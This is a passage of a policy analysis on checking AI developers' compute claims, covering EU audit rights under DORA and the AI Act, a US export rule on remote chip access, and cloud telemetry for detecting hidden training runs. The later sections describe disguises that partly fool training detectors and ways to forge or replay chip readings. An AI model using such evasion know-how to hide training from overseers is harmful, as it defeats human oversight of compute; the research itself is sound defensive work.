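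Insurers in the EU also come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers breakdowns and cyberattacks at financial firms' technology suppliers, and its audit rights are stronger on paper than those of the GDPR. For any service that supports a critical or important function, the European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires the contract to give the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". All three can copy important documents on site, and the supplier may not use other contracts or internal policies to obstruct them.

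The same article makes a large exception by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients. A cloud provider can nearly always argue this, because its customers share buildings, networks and often machines. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, also objected to the word "unrestricted". They called the phrase "very troublesome" and saw a contradiction with DORA's more detailed rules, which require audit and access rights without using that word.

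The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) is more explicit than the GDPR about subcontractors. The supplier's contract must state that each subcontractor will grant the financial firm and its regulators the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier does. Before signing, the firm must assess whether anything would obstruct its use of those rights. The supplier must tell the firm about major changes of subcontractor and wait until the firm has approved them or let the notice period run out.

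These rules concentrate on subcontractors whose failure would interrupt the service or weaken its security. If an insurer relies on the software firm's tool to handle claims, which it could well class as a critical function, Alder counts as such a subcontractor, and so does the company that rents Alder the chips Larch runs on. The data vendor and the reseller that supplied chips for training probably do not, because the tool would keep working if both went bankrupt. An insurer could therefore have a right to inspect the data centre where Larch runs but not the one where Alder trained it.

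In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. *Frontier AI And DORA*, a legal article on Mondaq, explains that the statement places no new duties on AI developers but reinforces the terms that banks and insurers must impose on them, including audit rights and control over subcontracting.

### Do financial firms use these rights?

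Some firms have not yet written these audit rights into their contracts. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) reports that Malta's financial regulator, in its 2025 checks, found that some firms had only part of the required terms and that in some cases there was no formal contract with the supplier. The GDPR had made firms familiar with flow-down clauses, which pass contract duties on to subcontractors, well before then.

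Bargaining power is part of the explanation. Alliancy's *Un an après l’application effective de DORA*, a French report on the first year of supervision, describes banks renegotiating every technology contract to add about twenty clauses. Banks have less bargaining power than very large suppliers, especially American ones, and want the European Commission to write standard terms. Their suppliers have the same trouble with their own subcontractors, to whom they must pass on the requirements.

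Customers can partly offset this weakness by auditing together. European banks and insurers formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group to do this, and it audited Google Cloud in 2020, working remotely because of the pandemic. In *DORA 252*, the supervisor EIOPA considered a joint audit of a supplier owned by its financial customers. The supplier's general meeting would approve the auditor. EIOPA accepted this on condition that each firm's management remained responsible for the auditor, scope, frequency and method, and that each firm kept the right to conduct its own audit.

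A similar pool of Alder's customers could afford specialists that no single insurer would hire. The specialists could examine Alder once for all the members, but the pool would have only the audit rights that its members' contracts gave it.

### Supervisors inside the cloud provider

Under DORA, EU supervisors also have access to the most important suppliers without relying on a customer's contract. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, including confidential ones, whereas Cen and colleagues could map only publicly disclosed AI deals. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors collected data from these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according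 to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

Each of the 19 critical suppliers has a Lead Overseer, which is one of three EU financial authorities. DORA (European Union, 2022) requires these suppliers to submit to on-site inspections. The overseer gives notice of an inspection unless doing so would defeat its purpose. A supplier that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. DORA also requires the overseer to publish each penalty, with narrow exceptions.

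When the overseer finds a problem, it can recommend a fix but cannot order the supplier to make it. If the supplier ignores the recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. That threat would be hard to carry out against a cloud provider on which a bank runs its payments. Libnanews' *Banks* notes that a bank keeps its own duties even when its supplier is supervised, and reports that the European Central Bank's plans for 2027 to 2029 include more inspections of how banks manage their suppliers.

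These inspections are slow. Alliancy reports that all 19 suppliers have come under audit. The audit of the French telecoms company Orange had already taken a year by November 2026, and Orange did not expect a result before February 2027. One of its legal directors said the auditors had needed time to understand the business. They had also insisted on examining the whole company, not just the division that serves businesses. By November, Orange had reduced about thirty points of concern to nine. A training run like Alder's 60-day rental could end long before such an audit did, so the auditor would need logs that are kept long after the run.

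The power is also weaker outside the EU. According to the European Union's *Preamble 81 To 90, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, an inspection there requires the supplier's consent, and the host country's authorities must not have objected. Under *Exercise Of The Powers Of The Lead Overseer Outside The Union*, an overseer that cannot inspect must document the consequences and take them into account in its recommendations. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes a non-binding arrangement with the United Kingdom that keeps both conditions and typically requires three to six weeks' notice. Many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, where a supplier could keep EU inspectors out by refusing consent.

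### What AI laws add

Apart from export rules for chips and disclosure laws for training data, AI laws put most of their duties on the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the EU's AI Act calls this company the "provider" of a system or model, which is easy to confuse with a cloud provider.

Article 25, the Act's main rule on supply chains, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that set prices for life or health insurance. The company behind such a system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools, services and components, specifying the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. If the software firm's tool priced life insurance, the firm would need an agreement with Alder. A data vendor or a cloud provider might also count as a supplier, since the Act's preamble mentions services for training and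 testing models. But Article 25 creates no general right of inspection, protects trade secrets, and does not require Alder to pass the duty on to its own suppliers.

Companies also have longer to prepare. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves the high-risk duties, including Article 25, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

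The package keeps the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which have been enforceable since August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation, which covers training compute, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with or without outside experts, and request access to it, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

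Both articles apply only to the model's developer. The Commission could use them to request the reseller's invoices from Alder, but not from the reseller itself, which is the firm best placed to contradict Alder. Evaluating Larch would not settle the matter either, because a finished model does not record how many operations were used to train it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false statements about following it. The framework must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any and gives the state no general right to inspect. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside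 audits of developers. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters, including cloud providers, to verify any customer buying enough compute to train a model the bill covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and like SB 53, it applies to a cloud company only if that company also develops frontier models. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office within the state's financial regulator.

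The White House has obtained a promise of outside auditors from AI companies without a statute. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before there are agreed standards to measure the companies against.

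An auditor hired by OpenAI can see OpenAI's records, but can see its suppliers' records only where OpenAI's contracts allow it. The six include a chip seller, Nvidia, and a large cloud provider, Google, but not Amazon or Microsoft. Nvidia's and Google's own auditors could in principle examine the supplier's side of a sale.

| Rule | Developer | Cloud provider | Data vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
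| GDPR, Article 28 | If it handles a customer's personal data | If that data passes through its machines | Not for data it sells on its own account | If it handles a customer's personal data |
| DORA | If a financial firm's critical service depends on its model | If it runs such a service; also directly, if designated | Probably not | If it supplies a financial firm |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Agreement on information and access | Possibly the same | Possibly the same | Yes, if it builds a high-risk system |
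| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents and model evaluation | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Auditor of its own choosing, if it signed | Google, but not Amazon or Microsoft | No | No |

### Can a certificate replace an inspection?

Cloud providers would rather show customers a certificate than let them conduct their own inspections. Under Amazon Web Services' standard GDPR terms, customers exercise their audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the outside audit it already commissions. If AWS declines a customer's request for a different inspection, the customer may end the contract. Providers have reasons beyond secrecy, since thousands of separate inspections would be expensive and would themselves be a security risk.

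European law treats certificates as only partial evidence. Under the GDPR, an approved certification can be "an element" in showing that a processor offers sufficient guarantees. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) allows financial firms to use certificates and suppliers' audit reports, but not to rely on them alone over time. The firm must check that a certificate is current and covers the systems that matter to it, and that the auditors tested whether the controls work in practice. It must also keep a contractual right to request changes to the certificate's scope and to carry out its own audits.

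The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, give an idea of what certifying an AI cloud involves. They call for independent assessments at least once a year. For many controls, the auditor examines written policies and checks that managers review them annually. Other controls require deeper checks, such as interviewing staff and inspecting code samples, test reports and logs to assess how a provider develops software. The guidelines cover matters such as security, logging and the separation of one customer from another. A provider could do well on all of these while renting Birch the chips for Alder's second training run.

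A random sample like Dean and Larsen's can also easily miss a single job, though it is good at detecting widespread mislabelling. Suppose a certifying auditor draws 25 jobs at random from 1,000 that ran on the reseller's chips. If only one of the 1,000 trained on an insurer's text, in breach of Alder's promise, the chance of drawing it is 2.5%. Drawing jobs in proportion to their compute would make a very large run easy to find but a small job even less likely to turn up. No method of sampling this reseller's jobs would find a run on another reseller's chips.

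Certificates work better for things that stay the same from one customer to the next. One competent team can test whether the reseller's meters count chip-hours correctly, and the test doesn't need repeating for each customer. But the certifier had no reason to examine how many chip-hours Alder used in the spring or which files it trained on. An auditor can rely on the certificate for the meter's accuracy but still needs the right to see the readings.

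## Can chip sellers be made to check their customers' customers?

A United States export rule makes chip sellers check their customers, whereas EU law relies mainly on customers to check their suppliers. Since 19 November 2026, a company that sells advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad has had to find out who rents computing power there. The data centre has a strong reason to answer because it wants the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments.

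BIS designed the rule to limit China's access to computing power, not to check what AI developers say about their models. But it extends further beyond the first contract than any of the AI laws above.

### Renting chips that could not be bought

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the restriction to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company could no longer have the chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore, but it could apparently still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by someone else.

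BIS supported that reading in 2009 and again in 2014, when it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning, quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that the provider does not ship or transmit any hardware, software or technology to the user.

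Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

### Earlier plans for customer checks

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they help detect money laundering. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed them for cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their scheme, the US government would set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that controls on rented chips can be more precise than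 controls on sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

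The proposal stalled. The department had issued no final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty. The revocation did not affect the order behind the identity checks, which dated from Trump's first term. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

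### When a sale needs a licence

The core of the new rule is section 744.24 of the US export regulations. Suppose a chip seller supplies a cloud provider in Japan. The provider leases chips to a reseller, which rents 2,000 H100s to Cedar, an invented company registered in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen.

The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own product. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, as Cedar's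 is. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS decides each application individually.

Total processing performance measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives 15,832. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result because each number has half as many bits. The limit falls between 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824, and 758, which total 12,000,656. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it. Cedar's 2,000 H100s total about 31.7 million, so the seller needs a licence if it knows about them.

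This limits a customer's capacity, but not how long the customer can use the chips. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s running for a year perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Renting 12,000 H100s for one day far exceeds the US limit but provides less than a twentieth of that compute. Knowing that a customer has stayed under 12 million is therefore little help in judging the size of the model it trained.

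A provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and work as a single unit, even if only a digital network connects them. But suppose Cedar rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and ran a separate job on each batch. Cedar would have more than nine times the limit in total, but probably no single provider would be over it. Somebody would have to combine the ten providers' records to find the total.

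BIS also has an older control. It interprets the 2023 wording "for an entity" as already covering chips in a data centre where a restricted company uses more than 50% of the compute. If an operator with 1,000 H100s rented 700 to Cedar, it would be below the new limit, but the older control would apply. If it had 100,000 and rented 20,000 to Cedar, the new control would apply instead. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia adopted a similar test, telling data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

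### What the seller has to find out

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to pass it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

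If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. The seller cannot enter the building or read the operator's logs, but it can withhold the chips, which gives an ordinary commercial question much of the force of an audit right. The presumption also affects honest operators who cannot answer because their contracts promise customers confidentiality.

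Sellers have good reason to take the duty seriously. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines through its Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese company, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments.

The reseller makes Cedar harder to identify. The cloud provider in Japan can truthfully report that its customer is the reseller and that the reseller has no Chinese owners. The licence requirement still covers Cedar because, as a second National Law Review (2026) article explains, it includes access through an intermediary. The seller is therefore responsible for a customer who may be missing from the information BIS expressly tells it to collect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)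 advises suppliers and operators that they may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not provide it. A careful seller would have the provider ask the reseller who its customers are, but this amounts to a flow-down clause and can fail in the same places.

The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre starts giving restricted companies more than the permitted capacity, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever makes it needs authorisation. The seller must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale. A data centre that was already serving such companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end their access.

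### Who owns the customer?

Cedar would be fairly easy to identify, since its parent is openly in Shenzhen. Suppose instead that a Shanghai fund owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60% of Cedar. The fund has only a 36% economic share of Cedar, but it controls the holding company, which controls Cedar. A check that looked one level up would find only the Cayman company.

BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Lawyers differ on how far the rule reaches. The licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the note on customer checks refers to any direct or indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the note as broadening the meaning of "ultimate parent". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License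 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that companies owned or controlled by restricted persons are covered outright. A company with a large Chinese minority shareholder would have to report the stake but might or might not count as restricted.

However BIS settles that question, the checks depend on truthful records. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites industry insiders who say Chinese AI companies are already looking for ways to use American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. A locally owned firm could pass an ownership check even if a Chinese developer paid for the chips and chose what to run on them.

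The BIS rule covers access provided "for" a restricted company, and according to the preamble this includes renting chips to an outside firm that trains models for one. This is hard to prove. A provider can compare the ownership records with other evidence, such as who pays the bills and whose engineers log in, but a well-prepared front company can arrange much of this too. The insiders still consider such arrangements risky and expect clusters large enough to train new models to be hard to find.

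The intermediary may also have a reason to hide who its customers are. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. If a company did that, its own customer list would be poor evidence of where the chips went. An outside auditor could check the list against payments and system logs, but the seller's right to ask questions does not include a right to such an audit.

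### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access to chips through cloud services, and WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new statute. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

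*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the rule's text as calling the control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly strong for new sales, because export law already lets BIS restrict a shipment according to what the buyer will do with it. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company installed years ago, because BIS has to argue that renting them to a different customer is a transfer even though the chips stay in the same rack. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the new licences would lift for existing data centres.

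BIS also maintains that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main user is a restricted company, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But many of them could cite the 2009 and 2014 advice in their defence.

BIS will have to issue the licences and enforce the rule, although it did not write it. Its press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that the government was divided. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

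### Data centres inside the United States

The National Law Review points out that section 744.24 covers only exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it. This gives a company that cannot rent in Malaysia a reason to try the United States.

This gap is partly offset because American investigators can get a court order for a Texan provider's records much more easily than for a Malaysian one's. But they first need a reason to suspect a particular customer, which routine checks are meant to provide. The 2024 proposal would have helped because it applied to US cloud companies and their foreign customers wherever the chips were.

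### The cost to operators and to Chinese developers

The rule took effect three days after its release, leaving overseas operators little time to prepare. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition. According to the Hindustan Times, bankers are reconsidering plans to fund Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to supply computing power to ByteDance. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

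That figure mixes the rule's intended effects with its unintended ones. The US government wanted to stop contracts to train Chinese companies' models, but it did not want to delay a Brazilian hospital whose provider cannot complete the paperwork. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. But the same rule requires separate licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Sellers that use this exception must send BIS monthly reports of the parties, quantities and processing performance. Those reports could help anyone counting chips in the five countries, if BIS were willing to share them.

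Chinese companies expect the rule to slow them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. SemiAnalysis expects it to close off most remote access for Chinese laboratories, which may then move training to China and keep inference overseas. People familiar with DeepSeek's work said the company was already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to a newspaper report carried by the Hindustan Times.

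These forecasts and early reactions from the rule's first weeks suggest that it affects companies that rent chips openly, but they don't show whether customer checks can find companies that hide. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China itself. Checking the customers of overseas data centres would not find those chips.

### Who has access, and what the chips compute

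The customer checks establish who can use the chips but not what the chips compute, which the rule depends on in a few places. For example, it exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users. A restricted company can rent any number of chips for this purpose, provided that it uses them for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. If the company trained a language model on them at night, the customer checks would not reveal it, because the company's name and owners would stay the same. The operator would have to detect the change from the chips' behaviour.

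The same problem arises when a non-Chinese customer trains a model and a Chinese company receives it. The seller might discover an existing agreement between them when checking the sale, but could not discover one made two years later. The rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so BIS cannot use that control when the trained model leaves the data centre.

Even the ownership check is too narrow to verify developers' claims about their own compute. Suppose Alder's affiliate Birch rents chips in a Japanese data centre. The seller has to learn whether Birch has owners in a restricted country, which it does not, but doesn't have to learn that Birch belongs to Alder. If the check required every owner's name, an auditor with access to the answers could count Birch's chips as part of Alder's total, but would still not know whether those chips had spent two months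 training a model or answering customers' requests.

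## What can a cloud provider learn about a workload without reading it?

Unlike a chip seller, the company that runs the data centre can often tell whether Birch's chips are training a model or answering requests. It meters the chips' power, manages the network between them and bills for their time, all without opening Birch's files.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use this position to check on AI developers, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering. The scheme would cover only customers that rent enough chips to develop or run the most capable models at scale. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much compute, and regulators could request those records when the law allows. As verifiers, they would compare what a customer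 declared with what the hardware did. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off a customer's compute, for example until the customer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run.

As a verifier, the provider tests claims like Alder's. If Alder declared that it had trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider would check the declaration against its own measurements and report any mismatch.

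Very little of this is compulsory. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, pointed out in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. The November export rule requires chip sellers to ask foreign data centres about their customers, but does not create a general duty to classify the workloads customers run. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider has a strong incentive to help a developer make false reports if the two are partners or the same firm, and they want extra outside scrutiny in those cases.

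### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They sorted the available data into five layers.

| Layer | Examples | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
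| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines worked together, and probably on what kind of task | Only by changing the work itself, which probably slows it down |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Only by changing the work itself, which probably slows it down |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | Which model the customer trained, and on what | Providers do not normally see it |

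Providers already collected the first three layers in 2024, and some collected the fourth. Even billing records can settle some claims. Alder's 17.3 million chip-hours could deliver at most 6.2 × 10^25 operations at an H100's rated peak for 16-bit numbers, so Alder could not have passed 10^26 on those chips using 16-bit numbers alone. The chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but Alder would have needed to keep them at about 80% of their peak for 60 days to pass 10^26, roughly double the plausible rate for a large run.

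Network records can help separate one training run from another, which matters because the legal thresholds apply to a single model. If all 12,000 chips exchanged data constantly for 60 days, they were probably training one model. If they worked in twelve groups of 1,000 that never communicated, each group could have done only a twelfth of the work. But one group could have continued training a model that another had saved, so the provider would also need to check whether files moved between groups.

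Providers also meter traffic in and out of the data centre, and some bill for it. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. If Birch sent Alder a finished model, Alder's provider could see a file of that size arrive, but could not tell from the size whether it was a model, a dataset or a backup.

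### Why the code and data stay out of reach

Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers largely could not check which data or code a customer used without looking at confidential material. Providers promise not to look at customers' files without permission, except when necessary to keep the service running or when required by law. A developer would have commercial reasons to insist on that promise, especially if its provider also sells AI models.

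Better meters would not solve the problem, because a chip uses almost the same power wherever the transcripts in Larch's training set came from.

Confidential computing might eventually let a provider confirm a fact about a workload without seeing the rest of it. The customer's code runs in a protected part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read, and the chip signs a statement about what ran there. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. Heim and colleagues thought customers might use it to prove that they had or had not trained on a particular dataset, but nobody had yet fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

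### Why training looks different from inference

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) distinguishes the three phases of a training step in recordings of a chip's power supply. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight should change to improve those predictions. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

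*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because of its extra phases. It argues that no disguise can eliminate the extra energy use without giving up some of the training. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, and a chip running inference on three times as many tokens could use just as much energy as one that is training. A checker therefore also needs to know how the chip's activity changes over time.

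Memory use is one clue that a workload is training. During the optimiser update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update made training stand out more than anything else. Training also needs more memory than inference for the same model, because it has to store a proposed change for every weight, and usually one or two running averages as well.

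Traffic between chips can also help a provider distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different data and then combine their proposed changes to the model before the next step. Rahman and Tajdari point out that ordinary inference produces a different traffic pattern.

The exchange also makes power use rise and fall about once a second during training, because chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate. The chips all do this together, so the pattern can show up at the building's electricity meter. Inference has no such shared cycle, because users send requests of different lengths at irregular times and the software keeps adding new requests to those already running.

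These patterns depend on current methods and may change. For instance, a training method that needed less communication would weaken the rhythm. Heim and colleagues expect that providers will have to update their classifiers as algorithms and hardware develop.

### Nine readings a second

Earlier classifiers had done well in the laboratory. Heim and colleagues cite one that told apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, and that customers might try to hide what they were doing.

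Rahman and Tajdari tested that second concern. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool used in another study added at least 1,200% to the running time. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

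The classifier combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a recording by a series of yes-or-no questions. It separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time. On undisguised work, it was at least 99% accurate even for a chip model it had not been trained on, which would help a provider that installs new hardware every year.

In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to make training look like something else. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise once it had been trained on examples. For 15 of the 20 types of disguise, it still caught at least 90% of the runs when the researchers left that type out of its training data. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types, which the researchers had designed after studying how an earlier version of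 the classifier worked. A provider would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

Disguised training on several chips at once was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips revealed it. This is encouraging because training a large model takes thousands of chips. But the experiments used at most eight chips and about 117 chip-hours in total, which Alder's 12,000 chips would use in 35 seconds.

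The result also depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. A customer who rents chips controls its own software, but the provider can take the readings from the host machine. A company that trains models in its own data centre controls everything, so it could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections against this: chips whose readings the owner cannot alter, signatures that show where each reading came from, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. The last two depend on keys and checks built into the hardware, so a provider could not supply these protections with ordinary software alone.

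### Measuring from outside the chip

A checker can avoid relying on the chip's own readings by attaching a meter to its power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data.

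The researchers then tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers designed the rule for that disguise, so this result is weaker evidence about untested disguises.

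Putting a probe on every chip would also be a large undertaking. Alder's rental would need 12,000 probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to keep staff on site.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm with a single meter for the whole building. The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is busy. In their tests, a method that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. They replaced it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes, which caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each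 averaged over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings in its strongest form. A full day of metering still detected at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms for one legitimate run in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%, so a developer would have to rent roughly two to four times as many chip-hours to hide the run.

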